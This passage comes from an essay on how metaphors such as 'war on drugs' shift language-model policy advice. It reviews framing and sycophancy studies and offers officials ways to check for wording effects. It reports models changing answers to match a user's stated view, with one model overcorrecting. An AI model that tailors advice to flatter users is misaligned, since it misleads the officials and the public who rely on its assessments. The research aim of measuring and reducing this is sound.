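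Lior and colleagues found that rewording shifts models' judgements much as it shifts people's, and they ask whether developers should preserve such human-like effects or reduce them for the sake of fairness and consistency. The answer depends on the task. A speechwriter who wants to predict how residents will react to "war on drugs" needs a model that responds to the phrase as they do. But when an official is choosing between raids and clinics, the model's estimate of what works should stay the same whether or not the policy is described as a war.

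Much of the disagreement over the official's request disappears if the model treats the goal and the measures separately. The official is entitled to set the goal, but the wording of the question doesn't affect whether raids or clinics prevent more deaths. A good reply could keep the official's language, judge each measure by the evidence, and mention the metaphor only where it leaves the goal unclear, as "win" does here. If the official doesn't clarify, the model can reasonably assume the goal is fewer deaths, because the request gives figures only on deaths.

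### Remedies tested on models

Nobody seems to have tested a remedy on conflict metaphors. The available methods deal with other kinds of framing or with pressure from the user, and most of the tests used small models.

Telling a model to be objective can make framing effects worse. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between two options in fields such as medical triage and law. They rewrote each case to emphasise a value that favoured the option the model had rejected, to contrast short-term with long-term consequences, or to describe the rejected option more vividly. The table gives the share of decisions that changed as a result. VALIGN is the researchers' own method for reducing framing effects.

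| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

With two options, two unrelated answers would differ about half the time, so the instruction seems to have made the decisions erratic rather than more responsive to the framing. Asking these models to reason before deciding also increased the number of changes.

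Rewriting that emphasised a value changed about twice as many decisions as an ordinary paraphrase did, while vivid wording changed no more than the paraphrase. If metaphors work the same way, "war" will affect advice more by suggesting what matters, such as safety or victory, than by being colourful.

VALIGN prompts the model to step back from urgency and emotion and follow its core values, then strengthens an internal activity pattern associated with those values and removes patterns associated with vividness and time. The second step requires access to the model's internals, which a city using a commercial chatbot does not have. VALIGN also makes advice more consistent by relying on the model's values, but a public official may have good reason to want advice based on the city's own priorities.

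*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses only prompts. The model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, drafts a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, this reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% on average across eight models. The method needs four model calls per question instead of one.

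The result may not apply to policy advice. The test questions gave too little information to favour either group, so "Unknown" was always the correct answer, and a model could become both fairer and more consistent by choosing it more often. An official who needs a drug policy can't use that answer. The method also depends on finding an opposite framing. "Men are more rational than women" can become "women are more emotional than men", but "win the war on drugs" has no obvious opposite, so a test would have to compare it with a plain version instead.

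Bhalla and Gligorić tested a similar idea on 500 debate questions. They added remarks such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case" and compared how often models answered "yes" after each kind. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, so 0 means the remarks made no difference and 1 means a model answered "yes" ten times as often after encouraging remarks as after discouraging ones. Telling models not to be sycophantic, meaning not to adjust their answers to please the user, lowered the score for some models and raised it for others.

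A better remedy was to show the model ten worked examples of how to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For the most confident remarks, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40, a ratio of about 25 to 1, to 0.02, almost no difference. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when the prompt contained actual evidence. But Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected to −0.37, answering "yes" less than half as often when the user endorsed a claim as when the user rejected it. The examples and extra reasoning also make every request longer and more expensive.

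Giving a model more background is not a reliable remedy either. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read up to four cards of extra information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The difference between the "lives saved" and "lives lost" wordings was clearly below 10 percentage points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and number of cards. The study left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. A current reasoning model may therefore need less correction than the small models tested, though a war metaphor is a different kind of framing and could still affect it.

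### What an official can do now

An official can ask the question twice, once as a fight and once in other terms, using separate conversations so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. The official can then compare the recommended measures, their order and the stated goal, ignoring differences in vocabulary. Any measure that appears in only one answer deserves a closer look, whichever wording produced it.

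A single pair of answers can differ by chance, so it helps to ask each question several times. If raids come first in nine of ten answers to the war question and three of ten answers to the plain one, the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the counts are six and four, it easily could be. Twenty answers are far too few to detect an average shift of 2 points, the best estimate of the effect in people, but they can show whether a recommendation depends heavily on the wording.

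Stating the goal directly should also help, as should mentioning if the city has no preference between policing and treatment. Asking which measures would work is better than announcing which ones will. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy rose as users moved from asking a question to making a statement and then to expressing a firm conviction.

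### When a small shift matters

A 2-point shift hardly matters for one official. But if 1,000 officials describe drugs as a war when they ask for advice, and the metaphor makes the model 2 percentage points more likely to recommend raids first, about 20 of them will see raids at the top of the list instead of another measure. How many cities then act differently depends on how many officials adopt the advice unchanged.

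Officials use models, at least in defence. Elbaum and Panter write that US national security customers have begun to use versions of commercial models, and expect time-pressed staff to rely on these models for strategic analysis within a few years. Jensen and colleagues also describe models coming into use in defence and national-security work. Neither study covers city government or measures how often officials follow the models' advice.

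Any errors that conflict metaphors cause in a model's advice might not cancel out across many decisions, because most would be in the same direction. "War on drugs" is a common phrase, and few officials describe drug policy in terms of peace. Human advisers would react to the phrase differently from one another, but cities that use the same model would get advice with the same tendencies.

Consulting a second model helps only if the two give different advice. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave detectably different advice on escalation, but none differed detectably on whether a country should build nuclear weapons. Nobody has compared models in the same way on whether and how much a war metaphor changes their advice on drug policy.

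Human review catches less than one might expect, because a list that starts with raids can look sensible to someone who hasn't seen the other list. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the options those humans see. Similarly, a city council can debate every measure it is given and never discuss the injection rooms that the model left out. The council would be better protected if its health department wrote its own list before reading the model's.
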